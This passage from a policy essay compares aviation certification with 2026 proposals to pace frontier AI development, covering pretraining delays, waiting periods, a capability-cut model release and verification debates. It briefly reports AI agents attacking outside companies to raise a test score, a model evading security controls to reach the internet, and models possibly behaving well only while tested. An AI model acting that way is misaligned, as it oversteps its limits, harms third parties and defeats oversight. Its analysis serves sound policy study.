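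Anthropic has gone further by giving outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They can report what they find but, unlike bank supervisors, have no government power behind them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is preparing to go public and is winning the race it wants to slow.

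Even a strict approval system would come too late if it applied only to sales, because an AI system can cause harm without being sold. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test.

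Aviation addresses this problem by requiring a company to get permission before it flies a prototype, and normally to test it away from crowded areas. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 would similarly let the government block the training and internal use of a frontier model as well as its release.

### Whether competitors face the same demand

An AI company that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful rival. If every company slows down, none falls behind, but each can still gain by speeding up again. Makers of large aeroplanes mostly avoid this problem because American and European rules bind them all. Amodei wants rules that bind all AI companies too, and says that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support because they raise legal problems.

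An American rule would still not cover developers in other countries. A government can keep an uncertified airliner out of its airspace, but it cannot easily stop people from downloading a model whose weights a foreign company has published. The company also cannot recall those copies the way a car maker can recall its cars.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that national rules would be enough. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he writes for, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would seek an international agreement. Amodei also wants talks with China, but he considers a full pause infeasible and thinks careful development can make the risks very small.

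The FAA and EASA agreed on most of their rules over several decades, which offers some hope that countries could agree on rules for frontier AI. But their governments were allies, and each could inspect the other's aircraft. A training run in a foreign data centre is much harder to inspect.

### What AI developers have given up

Some AI developers have slowed capability work for the sake of safety without a common rule requiring it. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that the next generation of models needed better security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) than were in place at the time. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development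 to alignment and other safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would be about half of a three-month lead. Yet Lifland's group estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is delayed.

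Lifland's estimate covers only one possible benefit. Anthropic said it wanted the time to improve its security and alignment, which could make the next model safer even if the pause barely delayed it. But nobody has published a measure of that improvement. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have paused anyway, between training runs. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake delay.

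Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei suggests a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested both ideas in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126. During each wait, researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, an extra year would require a wait of nearly six months for every model.

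OpenAI paused training after the attack on Hugging Face. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September the company delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet. These delays resemble grounding an aircraft type after a crash more than refusing to certify it in advance. Lotz reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

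The best-measured case comes from the Chinese company Moonshot, which removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
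|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Moonshot had the more capable version and chose not to release it, even though a rival's open model scored higher than the one it did release. The case therefore meets two of the three conditions for an accepted capability cost more clearly than most of the aviation cases do. It fits the remaining condition less well, because Moonshot rejected the stronger version for a skill it knew to be dangerous, not for missing evidence of safety. Removing the data also does not show that the released model is safe.

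The loss of capability was also limited. The released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over its predecessor and scored within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a general coding test. Most customers lost little, but the model was less useful to people who test their own systems for weaknesses.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. The known cases support Mowshowitz's more modest description. They show that competition does not rule out restraint, but the measured losses are a few weeks and a few percentage points, far less than the capability lost by leaving neural networks out of an aircraft.

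### Specifying what a general-purpose model should do

An aircraft function has a specific job and a bounded operational design domain (ODD). A general-purpose model may write software for one user and answer medical questions for another, and users choose tasks its developer never considered. Nobody can list all the conditions in which it will be used, so nobody can show that the test data cover them.

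One reply is to approve particular uses instead of the whole model. A hospital could have a model tested on patients' notes and approved for summarising them. This would bring back a bounded domain, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from using the same model to plan an attack.

Another reply is that regulators need only specify what a model must not do. Amodei's June proposal covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Aviation certification starts in a similar way, with a list of bad outcomes rather than a full description of good flying. A developer could then argue that its model lacks the skill to cause a given disaster. Researchers have drafted such safety cases for cyberattacks, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) re-examines the foundations of frontier AI safety cases. But this argument fails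 once the model has the skill. If a model can exploit 81% of the flaws in a test, its developer has to argue instead that the safeguards will work.

Testing those safeguards is harder than testing a landing system. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. Attackers deliberately search for requests that will fool a chatbot, whereas the fog that might fool a runway detector occurs by chance. A capable model might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. In that case, the calculations for flight hours and road miles would be wrong to assume that the test is a fair sample of later use.

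That assumption needs care even for cars. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. But a car that averages exactly one failure per million miles would have a 37% chance of driving that far without one. Reaching 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million miles would take about three million miles without an intervention.

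Dalrymple and colleagues turn to mathematical models because testing has these limits. Critics answer that a proof can't cover the physical world. Proof tools can handle a computer program because its rules are complete, but biology has no complete set of rules. Even where physicists know the rules, they can rarely measure the starting conditions well enough to predict the effects of an AI system's actions. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic says that some of the proposed proofs would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

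Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm is hard to define formally, and allow several specifications or a limit on the probability of harm where a full proof is impossible. The world model can also use cautious assumptions, as the car rules do when they assume that the vehicle ahead may brake as hard as it can. Other supporters reply, correctly, that AI is making proofs much easier to write and check, but this helps mainly with the verifier. Someone still has to decide what counts as harm and whether the world model is accurate. A rule such as "do not help anyone make a weapon" is much harder to specify than the drone's altitude limit.

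They also disagree about how much capability developers would have to give up for a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues think guaranteed systems could plausibly remain competitive with ordinary ones. Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to build verified software, but thinks that replacing general AI with such tools would be uncompetitive. The avionics examples support Hatfield-Dodds's view for now. Engineers proved useful properties only of small networks, sometimes with a large loss of accuracy, and frontier models are vastly larger.

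Lifland's group would rather avoid the problem by limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Regulators could measure this without settling what a safe model is, much as the first European rule for automated lane keeping set a speed limit of 60 km/h. Such a cap is crude and would hold back harmless research too, but it does not depend on a safety argument that nobody yet knows how to check.

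### Fallbacks, accidents and customers

When a regulator refuses an automatic landing system, pilots land the aircraft themselves. Similarly, if an AI developer holds back its next model, users can keep using the current one, which makes a delay of weeks or months easier to accept. A ban on all learned models would be harder to accept, since no conventional program can do most of what they do.

Long delays would also harm people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to speed up such cures. The FAA faced a similar problem when its requirements kept useful instruments out of small aeroplanes. A rule for AI would need some way to count the people harmed by delay as well as those it protects.

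An air crash is usually public within hours, and investigators publish their findings. The attack on Hugging Face was visible too, because it hit outside companies. Amodei wants every AI company to act as if the incident had happened to it, which is how aviation treats a serious fault in a common part. But when a model behaves badly inside its developer's own systems, there may be no outside witnesses, and a fraud or cyberattack may never be traced to the model that helped.

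Much of aviation's safety knowledge also came from crashes that each killed at most a few hundred people. The worst accidents frontier AI developers fear could be far larger. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the first serious accident might be on that scale, developers can't rely on learning from accidents.

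Frontier AI developers face less pressure from customers over safety than aircraft makers do. An airline that buys an unsafe aircraft puts its own passengers and business at risk. Much of the danger from a frontier model falls on people who never bought it, so its customers resemble buyers of driver-supervised cars, who accepted less assurance for a system that worked on more roads. Businesses have reasons to want a model that doesn't leak their data or delete their files, but those reasons don't apply to preventing it from helping someone make biological weapons.

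Amodei says employees can supply some of the missing pressure. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says other companies then take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that applicants may praise a practice just to get the job. Another limitation is that employees can influence only the companies they might work for.

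### Slow adoption without new rules

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a different lesson from industries like aviation. They argue that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have to learn to use it and regulators want evidence. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades.

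One hospital tool was designed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but outside researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions partly reflected what the doctor already knew. Failures like this make hospitals cautious even without a special law on frontier models.

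The aviation record fits this account well. Daedalean's traffic detector still had no recorded approval at least four years after the company applied, and the FAA did not have to restrict AI research to cause this delay. The post *AI is not normal technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much AI will change, but accepts that they make good points about slow adoption in safety-critical work. If they are right, much of what the precedent supports is already happening, because the authorities for aircraft, cars and medicines control how AI is used in their fields.

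Those authorities have no say over an AI company that uses a new model for its own research, or a criminal who downloads one. Neither has to wait for organisations to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor treat misuse as a separate problem, for which they recommend resilience, meaning defences spread throughout society. Their follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), warns that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into harsher and less effective measures, such as trying to stop dangerous models from spreading. It argues that controls on models are brittle because everything depends on a single chokepoint.

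This is a good reason not to rely on approval alone, but it doesn't remove the case for approval. Aviation uses both kinds of protection, with regulators certifying aircraft and airports still keeping fire engines. The two approaches compete mainly when a rule on models uses up money or political effort that would have gone into defences.

### The 737 MAX and the wrong hazard class

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months of each other, although the model had gone through the certification system that Amodei and others want to copy. The flight-control function responsible, MCAS, could wrongly push the nose down. Boeing rated this as only a "major" failure in normal flight, and the usual probability limit for major failures is ten thousand times higher than for catastrophic ones. That rating allowed Boeing to let MCAS depend on one sensor at a time.

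The rating depended on pilots reacting within seconds. A congressional investigation found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012, and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing later let MCAS move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees per activation, up from 0.6. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it. In both accidents the crews faced several alarms at once, which the assessment had not properly considered.

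Boeing and Airbus had to meet the same safety rules, but commercial pressure still affected the assessment of MCAS. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model, so it had a strong reason to treat MCAS as a small change that pilots could handle with their existing skills. Equal rules remove the advantage of openly skipping a requirement, but a company can still gain by convincing itself and the regulator that a less demanding one applies.

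A regulator can also misjudge the risk after an accident. In December 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the fault. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months later.

Certification therefore gave confidence that the aircraft met its requirements, but did not guarantee safety in the worst case. The strictness of those requirements depended on somebody's judgement of the danger. AI developers make similar judgements. Dalrymple and colleagues compare Anthropic's AI Safety Levels to the integrity levels in ISO 26262. They say a model reaches Anthropic's third level if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools such as search engines, or can act on its own to a limited degree.

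An aircraft function's level depends on the consequences of its failure, while an AI model's safety level depends on what testers find it can do. If they miss a dangerous skill, the company will apply precautions that are too weak. Lifland thinks disputed judgements about whether to block a model are unavoidable at present because the science of assessing these risks is so immature. He would still let the government decide, because the alternative is to let each company weigh the dangers of its own product.
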